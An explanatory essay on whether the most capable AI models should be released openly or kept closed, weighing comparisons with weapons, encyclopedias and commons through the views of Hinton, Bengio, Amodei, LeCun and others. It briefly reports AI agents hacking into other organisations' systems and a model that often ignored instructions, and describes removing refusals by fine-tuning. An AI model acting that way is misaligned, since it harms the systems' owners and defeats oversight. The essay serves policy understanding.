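# Open or closed access to the most capable AI: the comparisons with weapons, knowledge commons and encyclopedias

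## What open and closed access mean, and how to test a comparison

The dispute over open and closed AI is about who should be able to use, copy and change the most capable AI models. Some companies keep their models on their own computers and sell access to them. Others publish their models online for anyone to download. The choice affects how easily a criminal can misuse a model and how much power a few companies end up with.

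Much of the argument over open and closed access relies on comparisons, because nobody has long experience with highly capable AI. The weapon comparison implies that developers and governments should control access to a highly capable model as they would to a dangerous weapon. The investor Vinod Khosla argued this against his fellow investor Marc Andreessen in 2024. The encyclopedia comparison implies that people should build and share AI as they do Wikipedia, by and for everyone, as the computer scientist Yann LeCun has argued. Hear This Idea's *Elizabeth Seger on Open Source AI*, a podcast episode with a researcher in AI governance, discusses both the "open sourcing" of nuclear designs and the open science movement. Judging any of these comparisons requires knowing what a developer actually gives away when it opens a model.

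### Models, weights and fine-tuning

A language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text (and often images) and produces a reply one piece at a time. It turns the input into numbers, then does a long series of multiplications and additions to calculate a score for every possible next piece of text. The software picks one of the likely pieces, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The numbers the model multiplies by are called weights, and they start out random. To train the model, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through it, measures how badly it predicted each next piece, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. The trained weights hold what the model has learned, from grammar to how to write a web page or find a security flaw in one.

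A finished model is therefore a very large file of numbers plus a fairly short program for running them. For downloadable models that program is public too, so anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to its download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*. That is about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes per weight, or 1.4 terabytes when compressed to half a byte per weight, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 notes in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*.

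Fine-tuning is further training that changes how an existing model behaves. Someone collects examples of the behaviour they want and trains the model on them, using the same procedure as before on a much smaller scale. A hospital might fine-tune a model on its radiology reports. Developers use fine-tuning to make a model refuse certain requests, such as one for a nerve agent recipe. Those refusals are stored in the weights, like everything else the model has learned, and more fine-tuning can remove them. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that researchers have found removing refusals surprisingly easy.

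The developer's other safeguards (filters on requests and replies, monitoring, account bans) run on the developer's computers, so they don't apply when someone downloads the file and runs it elsewhere. Meta explains in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that it gave its downloadable model Muse Spark Open additional safety training for this sort of reason. On the same day, PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) announced software support for fine-tuning the model, which honest developers want but anyone would also need to train the refusals away.

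### The steps of access

Open and closed access are the two ends of a range. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, describes the range as running from a company's internal use to the release of weights, data and code together. It helps to divide the range into six steps.

When a model is for internal use only, the developer's own staff use it, see what it does and can change or delete it at will. Outsiders get no benefit from it and cannot check the developer's claims about it. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra stayed at this level because the company dropped its planned release in September 2026 after finding that the model frequently ignored instructions, as the Korea Times reported in *OpenAI launches cheaper AI model, after scrapping one deemed unsafe* (2026).

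With vetted access, the developer lets in people or organisations it has checked. On 5 November 2026 OpenAI gave a small group of customers GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. These customers can use it for authorised security work, such as breaking into a system at its owner's request. As long as the weights stay with the developer, it can know who sends each request and can withdraw access.

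With a public service, anyone with an account can use the model through a website, an app or an API (a connection through which other companies' software sends requests). Users can build products on it but never hold the weights. The developer no longer knows its users well, but it still handles every request. Newsroom America notes that Anthropic, for instance, screens requests automatically for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can shut accounts down. The developer can also replace the model while customers are relying on it. On 10 September 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek (2026) announced that from 14 September every request to its V4-Pro model would go to the newer V4.1-Flash, which gave customers whose products depended on how V4-Pro responded four days to adapt.

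In a service with fine-tuning, the customer uploads training examples, the developer's machines produce an adjusted copy of the model, and the customer uses that copy through the same service. This gives the customer real control over the model's behaviour, including some ability to weaken its refusals. The developer can still inspect the examples, test the adjusted copy before making it available, keep its filters in place, and delete the copy.

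When a developer releases a model's weights for download, users can run the model on their own machines with no internet connection, fine-tune it however they like, and pass copies on. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, likened such a model to a helper you take home, in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. The developer can't see what happens there, but it can attach a licence. DeepSeek publishes V4.1-Flash under the MIT licence, a short software licence that permits nearly everything. Moonshot wrote its own terms for Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, a company that offers the model to others as a service and bills more than $20 million a year must sign a separate agreement, and a product with over 100 million monthly users must display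 the model's name. Although terms like these bind identifiable companies, they do little to restrain an anonymous user who has a copy of the model.

A model that can be downloaded can also be hard to run at home. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion weights, and Meta recommends running it on two high-end Apple desktops with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each. Kimi K3.1 Pro has more than three times as many weights. People without such hardware can rent an open-weight model from a hosting company. The host may apply its own filters, but customers who dislike them can switch to another host.

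A full open-source release includes a model's weights, its training code and enough information about the data for others to study and rebuild the model. With the weights alone, a user can run and alter the model without knowing how it was made. The full release also lets outsiders search the data for planted material or repeat the training with changes. The developer keeps no more control than under a weights-only release and also reveals how it built the model. Few developers go this far. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition. A Swiss public consortium did release the weights, data and training code of its national model. Companies and newspapers often call any downloadable model "open source", though most of these models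 are only open-weight.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

Publishing the weights is the one step a developer cannot reverse. Before publication, as Zhang sets out, the developer can update filters, revoke access, watch for misuse or shut the system down, but it can do none of these things to copies that other people hold. Each copy works as well as the original and has no link back to the developer. Taking the model off Hugging Face, the main site for sharing weights, removes only the copy stored there. A corrected version helps only those who install it, and someone who downloaded the model to do harm has good reason not to. In GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026), the law professor Chinmayi Sharma said the danger comes more from outsiders having the model than from their seeing it, because a user can keep running an old version even after the developer has found a serious vulnerability.

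Restricting downloads to approved people may not work for long either. Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model in early 2023, and within weeks somebody had posted them publicly.

Developers can open a closed model later, but they can't undo the release of an open one. That is a reason to wait when in doubt, although people who would have used the weights in the meantime lose out. Permanence can also help honest customers. DeepSeek lists V4 among the models it has open-sourced, so a business that held the V4-Pro weights could keep running them after September, whatever DeepSeek did with its own service.

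The largest models are a partial exception in practice. Few people own machines that can run a model with 1.4 terabytes of weights. If the big hosting companies all dropped such a model, casual users would probably lose access to it, while governments and well-funded groups that had kept a copy would still have it.

### Who releases what in late 2026

The most capable models are closed. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led on 3 December 2026 with a score of 368 on an index that puts models from different years on one scale. OpenAI and Google also offer their flagships, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, only through their own services. Several American companies publish the weights of less capable models. Raschka ranks Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December, first among American open-weight models, a position Meta had claimed for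 Muse Spark Open on 15 October. Meta and OpenAI each publish the weights of some models and keep others closed. Meta's strongest models, the Muse Wonder line, remain available only through its own service, according to *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (Arab48, 2026), and OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss-120b in August 2025.

The strongest downloadable models come from China. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own service from 23 October and published the weights on 4 November. Raschka gives it 337 points, a level that a closed model had reached about three months before his December count. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August and DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash in September. The electronics maker Xiaomi also publishes weights. Government rules may change who publishes and uses such models. *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) describes a Chinese proposal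 that would require companies to get approval before sharing frontier models abroad, with automatic approval for open-source technologies. It also reports an American order that restricts DeepSeek and its models in federal civilian procurement.

### A test for comparisons

A comparison justifies applying a policy from one case to another only if the features that made the policy work are also present in the new case. Other similarities matter little. If a frontier model were as dangerous as a nuclear weapon, that would be a strong reason to want control over it, but the methods that control nuclear weapons might not work on a file. Similarly, a model may hold as much knowledge as an encyclopedia without being something volunteers can correct page by page. If a comparison fails, other arguments may still support the policy.

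The features to look for are these.

1. A scarce physical ingredient. A nuclear bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which take large plants to make and which inspectors can count. Where such an ingredient exists, a government can guard it even if the knowledge gets out. The nearest thing in AI is the supply of advanced chips. Training a frontier model takes a vast number of them, and running a finished one takes far fewer.

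2. Ease of copying. The second centrifuge costs roughly as much to build as the first. The second copy of a file costs next to nothing, so a single leak can supply everyone. Weights are like software in this respect, and like a printed formula.

3. Possibility of recall. A carmaker can call back a faulty car. Any policy of releasing first and correcting later depends on something of the kind, which a hosted model has and a downloaded one lacks.

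4. Balance of harmful and beneficial uses. A ban on nerve agents costs society very little, because they have hardly any peaceful use. Frontier models are dual-use: the skill that repairs a program also helps to attack it. Moonshot left cybersecurity data out of the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit malicious use, Metro Libre reports, and on the company's own test the model still solved 81% of the problems, against 90.5% for an unrestricted version. That is one company's figure, but it suggests that a developer cannot easily cut out a harmful skill and leave the useful ones whole.

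5. Availability of defence. Wide release is safer where defenders can put the same knowledge to use, and quickly. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, and Mozilla has begun to release fixes. A new virus allows no such speed, since a vaccine takes far longer than a software patch. It also matters who holds the tools. After OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face's servers in July, the guardrails on closed models blocked part of the company's investigation, as CBS News reports, and it turned to open-weight models instead.

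6. Possibility of undoing a bad contribution. Wikipedia can let strangers edit because any other stranger can restore the earlier version of a page within seconds. Training spreads the effect of each example across billions of weights, so a model has no single page to restore. Its maintainers can go back to an earlier version of the whole file, but then they lose every good change made since.

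## The case for restricting the most capable AI as a weapon is restricted

People who compare frontier models with weapons want developers to keep the weights private and give outsiders access only through a service or after vetting. Few of them want to ban open-weight models. Some worry mostly about rival states, others about criminals and fanatics. A measure that stops a criminal may do nothing to stop the Chinese government.

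### Keeping AI from a rival state

Khosla and Andreessen argued on X in early March 2024, just after Elon Musk sued OpenAI, partly because it no longer published its work. Khosla, whose firm had invested $50 million in OpenAI in 2019, defended the company, and Andreessen accused him of lobbying to ban open-source AI. Khosla replied, "Would you open source the Manhattan Project?", referring to the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs. He added that AI was more serious for national security, because the United States was in a "tech economic war" with China that it had to win. *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker* (Confino, 2024) reprints the posts. Khosla did not want AI development to slow down, because he thought enemy states were a far bigger danger than the technology.

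Andreessen answered by taking the comparison literally. If AI in 2024 was like atomic technology in 1943, he wrote, then OpenAI ought to have security clearances, constant internal surveillance and 24-hour armed guards. He thought its real security was full of holes, and that Chinese spies could get in by bribing the cleaners to plug USB sticks into laptops. On that reasoning, the government had to nationalise OpenAI at once. Hetzner (2024), in *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the 'security equivalent of swiss cheese'*, explains that he meant this conclusion as mockery. Andreessen then called the reasoning absurd. He wrote that "AI isn't nukes, it's math," and that companies of every size, independent developers and open-source communities should be free to work on it.

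Andreessen had a good point that a company that keeps its weights off the internet can still lose them to a foreign intelligence service. Khosla accepted this and agreed that the government should both provide and require protection for the leading AI companies. But weak security at OpenAI does not justify giving the weights to everyone who could never have stolen them.

The remark about maths is less convincing. Much of the design of an atomic bomb is physics and maths too, and governments can control the bomb mainly because the material for it is so hard to make. So the remark casts doubt on whether anyone could control AI in the same way, but it doesn't show that AI is harmless.

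### Keeping AI from anyone who would misuse it

Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI, said that year that open source "enables more crazies to do crazy things", Tech Monitor reported. He thought that if AI was going to be dangerous, it might be better for a few big companies to develop it, preferably in several countries. In November 2023 LeCun asked whether open source could have stopped Skynet, the AI that attacks humanity in the Terminator films. According to Benzinga's *Let's open source nuclear weapons too*, Hinton replied, "Let's open source nuclear weapons too to make them safer".

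Hinton made the comparison again in Toronto in February 2024. He said that open-sourcing big models "is like being able to buy nuclear weapons at Radio Shack", an American chain of electronics shops, because bad actors can then fine-tune the models for all sorts of purposes. Balakrishnan and McIntyre (2024), in *AI can't be slowed down, Hinton says*, report that in the same talk he called slowing AI unrealistic because too much money was pushing it forward. He wanted regulators to concentrate on keeping large models closed.

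By November 2026 Hinton was comparing AI with medicines. Mediafax's *Un laureat Nobel avertizează* (2026), relaying an interview with the Guardian, reports that he called for mandatory independent testing before release, in which developers would have to show that a model's benefits outweigh its risks. This policy differs from restricting AI as a weapon, because a regulator approves drugs that pass its tests, whereas no test result would allow a shop to sell a nuclear weapon.

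Yoshua Bengio, who did much of the founding work on modern AI alongside Hinton and LeCun, prefers a comparison with biology. In his July 2024 essay *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he asks whether it would be best to publish the DNA sequence of an extremely dangerous virus. He writes that anyone who finds the answer obvious should think twice about publishing AI systems that reach or exceed human ability. Model weights are more like a DNA sequence than a bomb, because both are information that anyone can copy for almost nothing.

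Bengio finds the question painful because he credits open science with great progress. He thought that opening the models of 2024 was plausibly good for safety on balance, because academics could study them and they did not yet seem powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. He wants restriction to begin at a level of capability chosen by elected governments, not company heads. In his 2025 talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he credited open weights with spreading power more widely. He also said that some people might want humanity to disappear, and that nobody could keep a dangerous open model away from them.

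### What Amodei opposes and what he accepts

In July 2026 Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 came close to the best American models, and reports spread that US officials might bar American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Dozens of technology companies, including OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, responded with an open letter against restrictions on open weights, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Anthropic didn't sign, and critics accused it of wanting a ban to protect its closed models.

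Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered on 27 July in a statement on the company's website. He opposes a ban on open-weight models as a category and writes that Anthropic has never asked for one. He also opposes barring American businesses from using Chinese models. He argues that bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, so that ban would shield American AI companies from competition and do nothing about misuse. He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He agrees with the letter that open weights widen access, give customers more control and, for at least some uses, strengthen competition.

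His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for military dominance or repression. He writes that public weights make no difference to this danger, and that the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret for its army and security ministry. He also fears that people will use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and that models may have serious alignment problems, meaning they may pursue ends their developers did not intend. He does think open weights are potentially riskier in these cases, because developers can hardly monitor or guard them and cannot withdraw them.

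He asks for three measures:

- The United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and crack down on smuggling.
- Governments should act against industrial-scale distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the answers of a more capable one. Amodei thinks it can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of American ones.
- All sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should go through mandatory safety testing before release. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt.

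The testing rule matters most for open weights. If a model failed and its developer couldn't fix the problem, an effective rule would have to stop the release. Scott Alexander called the statement ambiguous in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, his August 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten. He noted that Amodei supports open-weight models that lack dangerous capabilities, but that the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. In late September, Anthropic argued that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 already posed a major cyberattack risk, Newsroom America reports. So Amodei rejects a ban but supports a rule that could keep the most capable models closed. But he also says that testing should settle how risky open models are, and he points to research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio that might make open weights safer.

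At Davos, Amodei applied the nuclear comparison to chips, saying in Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026) that selling advanced ones to China is "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Chips are at least physical goods that customs officers can stop at a border.

### The argument step by step

Taken together, these positions give an argument with four premises.

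1. One person or a small group with a sufficiently capable model could do mass harm. Hinton and Bengio rely on this. Amodei treats it as a serious possibility that tests should examine. Khosla doesn't need it, because the adversary he has in mind is a state.
2. Nobody can recall published weights, and users can remove their safeguards. Hinton, Bengio and Amodei all rely on at least part of this.
3. Defence does not keep up with attack. Hinton and Bengio hold that it may not, and Amodei worries about it most in biology.
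4. Restriction buys useful time. Khosla wants to stay ahead of China, and Bengio wants time for safety research. Amodei expects the delay to come mainly from controls on chips and distillation. Hinton's case depends on it least, since he wants to keep models out of the wrong hands and doubts that anyone can slow AI down.

If all four hold for a particular model, its developer should keep the weights private. If a model can't do mass harm, or defenders can easily cope with what it does, this argument is no reason to withhold it.

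Users do remove safeguards. Peter Garraghan, whose company Mindgard tests AI systems for weaknesses, told CBS News that every open-weight model has a version without them. Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under "abliterated", the usual term for such versions.

People disagree more about defence. The companies behind the July letter argued that defenders need models as good as the attackers' to detect and respond to threats. The older case for open software is similarly that more people find and fix flaws when everyone can read the code. In Transformer's *Lawrence Lessig is very worried about freely available AI model weights*, Lessig, a Harvard law professor who represented OpenAI whistleblowers, called this reasoning fallacious when applied to AI. He said that nobody proposed to prevent nuclear war by giving every country a bomb, and that believing in Linux (a free operating system)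 doesn't commit anyone to opening everything.

Hinton expects attackers to win because an attacker has to succeed only once, while a defender has to succeed every time. He said this at a Las Vegas conference in August 2026, where he also stressed how uncertain the future is (Egan, 2026, *Godfather of AI*). His reasoning is too simple for computer networks, because a break-in usually takes several steps and a defender who notices any one of them may be able to stop it.

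Biology is the better case for the premise. Amodei writes that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while defence would take years even if it went well. Bengio similarly argues against counting on many good AIs to defeat a few bad ones, because the attacker chooses the weapon and could prepare a pathogen in secret, then release it all at once. Neither shows that a current model can help someone make such a weapon.

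### Ten developers and one mistake

Restriction also faces a problem of numbers. Suppose ten developers each have a model that is too dangerous to publish. Each studies its own model honestly, but has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe and releasing it. The chance that any one developer holds back is 0.9, so the chance that all ten do is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, about 0.35. The chance that at least one releases is therefore

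1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65, or about 65%.

The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone. This can happen even if nobody is greedy or reckless. To keep the group's risk to 10%, each of the ten developers would have to keep its own chance of error to about 1%.

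The figure of 65% is right only if the developers' errors are independent, which is unlikely. Developers use many of the same tests and hire from the same universities, so they may miss the same dangers. If they all made the same mistakes, the chance of a release would fall back to 10%. For real groups of developers, the chance is probably somewhere between 10% and 65%.

Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that people in this position should defer to the group, for instance by voting. If release required six votes out of ten, and errors were still independent, the chance of a mistaken release would drop to about 0.015%. Voting helps much less if everyone shares a blind spot. Giving each developer a veto can block beneficial releases. If each has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking such a release dangerous, at least one of the ten will block it 65% of the time. So the curse supports making the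 decision jointly, or under common rules, but doesn't by itself support keeping everything closed. At present each developer of an open-weight model relies on its own judgement, with no shared standards, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom makes a broader argument by comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes partly to luck, since people cannot uninvent a technology.

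In his main example, anyone can set off a nuclear explosion by running an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Before physicists did the research, they could not have known that a real bomb would need material so hard to produce. Even if only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, a world of eight billion would contain 8,000 such people.

Bostrom hypothesizes that continued invention will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself, with far better policing to stop individuals and far better international cooperation to restrain states. He does not claim to have proved this.

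The forum post *Open source LLMs may prove Bostrom's vulnerable world* applies Bostrom's idea to downloadable language models. His argument shows why someone might want to restrict a technology before anyone has misused it, since the first misuse could be the disaster. But it applies to a language model only if the model can replace the laboratory, materials and practical skill that an attack requires, and the argument gives no reason to think that a particular model can.

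The argument also poses problems for people who favour restriction. If the dangerous knowledge will spread eventually, withholding weights only postpones the danger. Bostrom's more lasting remedy involves intensive surveillance of ordinary people, and a government with that power could itself do great harm.

Alexander expects highly capable open-weight models to be unsustainable in the long run, but he would not campaign for a ban now. He argues that governments hate preparing for disasters and overreact after them, so advocates should use their political influence against dangers that would arrive without warning, such as an AI takeover. With hacking, a few expensive attacks would provoke a ban long before the internet collapsed. He thinks the same is probably true of bioterrorism, since AI will double the effect of an attack before multiplying it a thousandfold, and a small attack would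 be enough to frighten governments. But he admits that bioterrorism is rare and AI progress is fast, so there might be no small attack before a catastrophic one.

A ban passed after the first attack would stop developers from publishing the next model, but it would not remove the one the attacker used. Alexander's plan therefore works only if the models already available when governments act are not yet capable of the worst harm.

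### A general-purpose model is not built to harm

A bomb exists to destroy things, while most people use a language model to write software or summarise documents. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist, criticised "doomerism" on stage with Hinton in Las Vegas and described AI as a powerful tool that, like every tool, can be used for good or harm.

People who favour restriction can reply that a model should be judged by what it can do, whatever its developer meant it for. Bengio makes this point in Business Today's *Godfather of AI Yoshua Bengio warns that AI could become a weapon* (2026), observing that the technology that designs new medicines could also design new pathogens. This answers the objection about purpose, but withholding a general-purpose model may still deprive a hospital or a small company of something valuable. The weapon comparison therefore gives better support for restricting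 particular abilities, such as finding security flaws or designing viruses, than for restricting every strong model.

### Secrecy and arms races

Treating AI as a weapon may also encourage governments to compete for it as they compete for weapons. In his posts, Khosla went straight from the Manhattan Project to a war that America had to win, and concluded that development should not slow down. Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to see what a company is doing. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed that their AI agents had hacked into other organisations' systems. Keeping a model's weights closed does not prevent this kind of harm if the developer cannot control the model.

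Bengio draws the opposite lesson from nuclear history. He cites the Baruch Plan of 1946, a failed US proposal to put atomic energy under international control, as evidence that rivals can at least discuss such arrangements. He thinks a treaty needs a shared interest and a way to check compliance. Checking is the hard part with AI because software is easy to change and hide, so he suggests building controls into the advanced chips used for training. *Anthropic's Mythos cybersecurity capabilities require urgent international cooperation* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he called for urgent international action in April 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model showed unusual hacking ability. Amodei also thinks safety testing would have to include China to be effective, and that China might agree because it too has reason to fear biological weapons.

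Restriction need not shut out all scrutiny either. Bengio proposes letting trusted researchers examine a company's code under conditions that stop them from taking it away, and having governments require that outside interests get a say in how the company is run. Few of these safeguards come automatically when a developer keeps its weights private, so a government that accepts the weapon comparison as a reason for closure would also have to require oversight, because secrecy alone would not provide the protection.

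### Who gains from restriction

Critics have long suspected that the companies calling for caution want to hold back their competitors. LeCun joined the argument between Khosla and Andreessen, saying that nobody was trying to ban closed AI, while some people were lobbying governments heavily to ban or limit open source. In July 2026 an editorial in the Indian newspaper Hindustan Times, *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI*, argued more specifically that chip controls, mandatory testing and action against distillation all favour companies that already own a lot of computing power. The investor David Sacks accused Amodei of wanting "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation.

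The charge has some substance. Anthropic sells access to closed models and has accused Chinese companies of distilling them, so it would benefit directly from a crackdown. Testing also takes up a larger share of a small company's income than of a large one's. But Amodei's testing rule would cover Anthropic's own models and exempt weaker ones. He also opposes a ban on Chinese models, the measure that would most obviously have helped his company.

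The open side has money at stake too. The Hindustan Times points out that Nvidia sells more chips when many companies build their own AI, and that Meta's free models undercut its rivals without hurting its advertising business. OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, but it signed the July letter, which defends distillation as ordinary practice.

These interests are a good reason to check claims about danger independently and to keep companies from writing the rules alone, but they don't show that the claims are false. Hinton no longer works for Google. Bengio runs a nonprofit and wants the leading companies, including Anthropic, to stop building more capable systems.

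## The case for sharing AI as an encyclopedia is shared

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Bengio, but he disagrees with both about open models. In a January 2024 interview with TIME, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta, he compared AI with Wikipedia. He has since left Meta and founded a company, AMI Labs. On 23 June 2026 he made much the same case at the United Nations in New York, in a speech that Richardson summarises in *UN Open Source Week 2026 Part 1* (2026).

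### LeCun's argument

His argument has four steps.

1. People will get most of their information through AI assistants. In 2024 this was a prediction. By 2026 he was telling the UN that people already ask an assistant before they look at a primary source or visit a library.
2. No single company can represent every language, culture and political outlook. Every AI system has biases, so a handful of American and Chinese companies would end up shaping what everyone learns. LeCun wants many different assistants for the same reason that he wants a diverse press.
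3. A system that serves everyone needs help from people all over the world, and they will give it only to something they can freely use. This is where Wikipedia comes in. LeCun says no company on the West Coast could have produced it, and that it works because the public writes it.
4. So the system has to be open.

The comparison with the press supports having many AI developers, but it doesn't obviously support making their models open. Newspapers differ from each other even though none lets its rivals reprint its articles. LeCun answers that most countries can't afford to train a good language model but could afford to fine-tune a published one. If only a few organisations can pay to train such a model, publishing it may be the cheapest way to get variety.

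The third step is weaker, because millions of people write reviews for Google Maps and posts for Reddit even though neither company gives them a copy of the product. A national library has more reason to ask what it will get in return for its archive. LeCun's Project Tapestry, in which partners would train a shared model without handing over their data, suits such contributors.

The argument also may not apply to the most capable models. A country that wants an assistant in its own language doesn't need the model that is best at finding security flaws, and LeCun told the UN that small models running locally would be enough for many uses in farming. But he also said that people will use the best system available. If so, a weaker open model wouldn't give him the diversity he wants.

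### "My good AI against your bad AI"

TIME asked LeCun what would happen if dangerous people got hold of powerful open models. Citing a new study by the research organisation RAND, he said that current models gave no help with biological weapons because they could only repeat what anyone could find with Google. He granted that future systems were "a different story". For those, he preferred to open the technology as widely as possible, so that progress would be fast and bad actors would always trail behind. He said people would then use good AI against bad AI.

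LeCun expected smarter, good AIs to take down the bad ones, much as police and armies deal with bad people. The interviewer pointed out that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which they would not have in a world of open-source AI. LeCun replied that Americans can buy guns anywhere, although the police keep their legal monopoly. When the interviewer asked whether that was going well, LeCun said guns were a much bigger danger to North Americans than AI.

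The gun example only weakly supports sharing AI. It shows that a state can survive when many people own weapons, but a lot of people die, and a gunman can't kill a million people at once. The reasoning about speed also has a gap. When a developer publishes a model, attackers and defenders get the same file on the same day, so attackers trail only if defenders have more people, more computers or an earlier start. According to the UN transcript, LeCun said the good guys are "certainly" faster, smarter and more numerous, but he offered no evidence.

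He did give reasons for thinking particular dangers overstated. A recipe for a biological weapon is fairly easy to get, he said, but building one is extremely hard, especially for someone who doesn't want to die from it. He also argued that a model that finds weaknesses in computer systems lets their owners fix them. He thinks language models mostly store and repeat facts, and can invent new things only in coding and mathematics. Because hacking depends heavily on code, that last argument doesn't cover it, and the danger from hacking depends on how well the defence works.

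LeCun's other favourite comparison is with the printing press. In the transcript that Belshaw published in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (2026), he likens restricting AI for security reasons to restricting printing in the 15th century, and calls it "medieval obscurantism". He does accept some limits. *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (TechCentral.ie, 2026) quotes him as saying in Paris that month, "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no." On the same visit, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he repeated his old accusation about lobbying against open source, this time naming Anthropic. The following month, Amodei denied seeking a ban.

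### Why knowledge can be given away

Economists call a good rival if one person's use of it leaves less for others, as with a loaf of bread. Model weights are nonrival, like a recipe, since a million people can download them and the original is still there. If a company charges $20 for something that costs nothing to copy, someone who would gain $5 from it goes without, and nobody else is better off. This is the economic case for giving knowledge away once it exists.

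But somebody has to pay for the first copy, which for a frontier model now costs billions of dollars. Running a model is also rival, because a chip that is working on one person's question can't work on another's. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) therefore argues that open models need publicly funded computers and institutions to run them. Harmful knowledge is non-rival as well, so a thousand criminals can use the same weights without getting in each other's way.

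Volunteers wrote Wikipedia for free. In his 2002 article *Coase's Penguin*, the legal scholar Yochai Benkler tried to explain how thousands of people could write Linux without a boss to direct them or a market price for each contribution. He called this kind of work commons-based peer production. It works best when people can divide a project into separate pieces, when some pieces are small enough to do in an evening, and when combining and checking the pieces takes little effort.

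An encyclopedia is easy to divide among many contributors, because someone can write about their village without waiting for the article on France. Training a frontier model is hard to divide this way, since it is one enormous calculation on thousands of connected chips. Some of the work around it is easier to divide, such as collecting texts in a small language or writing test questions. In OpenUK's *The Commons we have not (yet) created* (2026), Anastasia Stasenko, who runs the AI company Pleias, points to another difference: the people who built open-source software already had the laptop, internet connection and time they needed.

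### A commons has members and rules

In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that a shared pasture ends in ruin, because each herder gains by adding one more animal. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had shared pastures, forests and water for centuries without ruining them. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the common pasture than he could feed over the winter, and an official fined those who broke it.

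Hardin had described a pasture open to everyone, but the commons in Ostrom's villages belonged to a group that could keep other people out. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she listed the features that lasting commons shared. It was clear who was a member and what members could take. Members helped make the rules and monitored each other, and they had easy ways to settle disputes. Punishments started small and grew with repeated offences.

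Ostrom and Charlotte Hess applied this approach to knowledge in a 2007 book. Using knowledge doesn't deplete it, so the dangers are different. A company may restrict access to it, people may add worthless material, or nobody may maintain it. A knowledge commons still needs rules about who can add to it and what happens to people who damage it.

By this standard, a typical open-weight model isn't a commons. Anyone can take a copy, and nobody can see what they do with it or expel them. The users didn't write the licence and have no vote on the next version. Stasenko calls the arrangement "a tenancy", because the company can withdraw the model tomorrow. The company can't withdraw the copies people already have, but it can stop publishing new versions, and an old model soon falls behind.

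Stasenko wants a licence for AI like the GPL, a software licence that requires anyone who distributes a changed version to share its source code on the same terms. Companies that sold access to the model would also pay a share of their income into the commons, and the people who depended on it would govern it, somewhat like members.

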